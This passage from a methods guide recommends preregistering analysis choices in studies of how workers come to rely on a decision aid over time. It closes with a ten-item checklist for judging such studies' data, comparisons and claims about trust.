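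Researchers can prevent this by publicly registering their main choices before they see the results. For a study of reliance, these are the definition of following (including partial following), the source of ground truth, the measure of difficulty, the model and its main coefficient, the time scale, the exclusions and the treatment of missing answers. They should also state the smallest change in b₃ that would matter in practice and what they will do if the developer updates the aid. For lagged models, they should add the interval and the alternative models they will use as checks. They can still run other analyses if they label them as exploratory.

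### A checklist for published studies

A reader deciding whether to believe a study of change over time should look for:

1. Separate rates, with raw counts, for following right advice and following wrong advice.
2. A source of ground truth that didn't depend on the aid or on the worker's decision.
3. Results for the same workers at the start and the end, including the spread of individual changes.
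4. The number of workers and the number of errors the aid made, with margins of error that allow for repeated decisions by the same person.
5. The dates of updates and changes in rules, and evidence on whether the cases became harder or easier.
6. A comparison that separates the effect of use from other events in the same months.
7. The same trust questions throughout, with a check that workers still understood them in the same way.
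8. The number of people who left or skipped surveys, and how different they would have to be to reverse the result.
9. For any claim that trust drives reliance, at least three rounds of measurement, an analysis of change within workers, and data on whatever could have changed both.
10. A plan registered in advance, with any departures from it explained.
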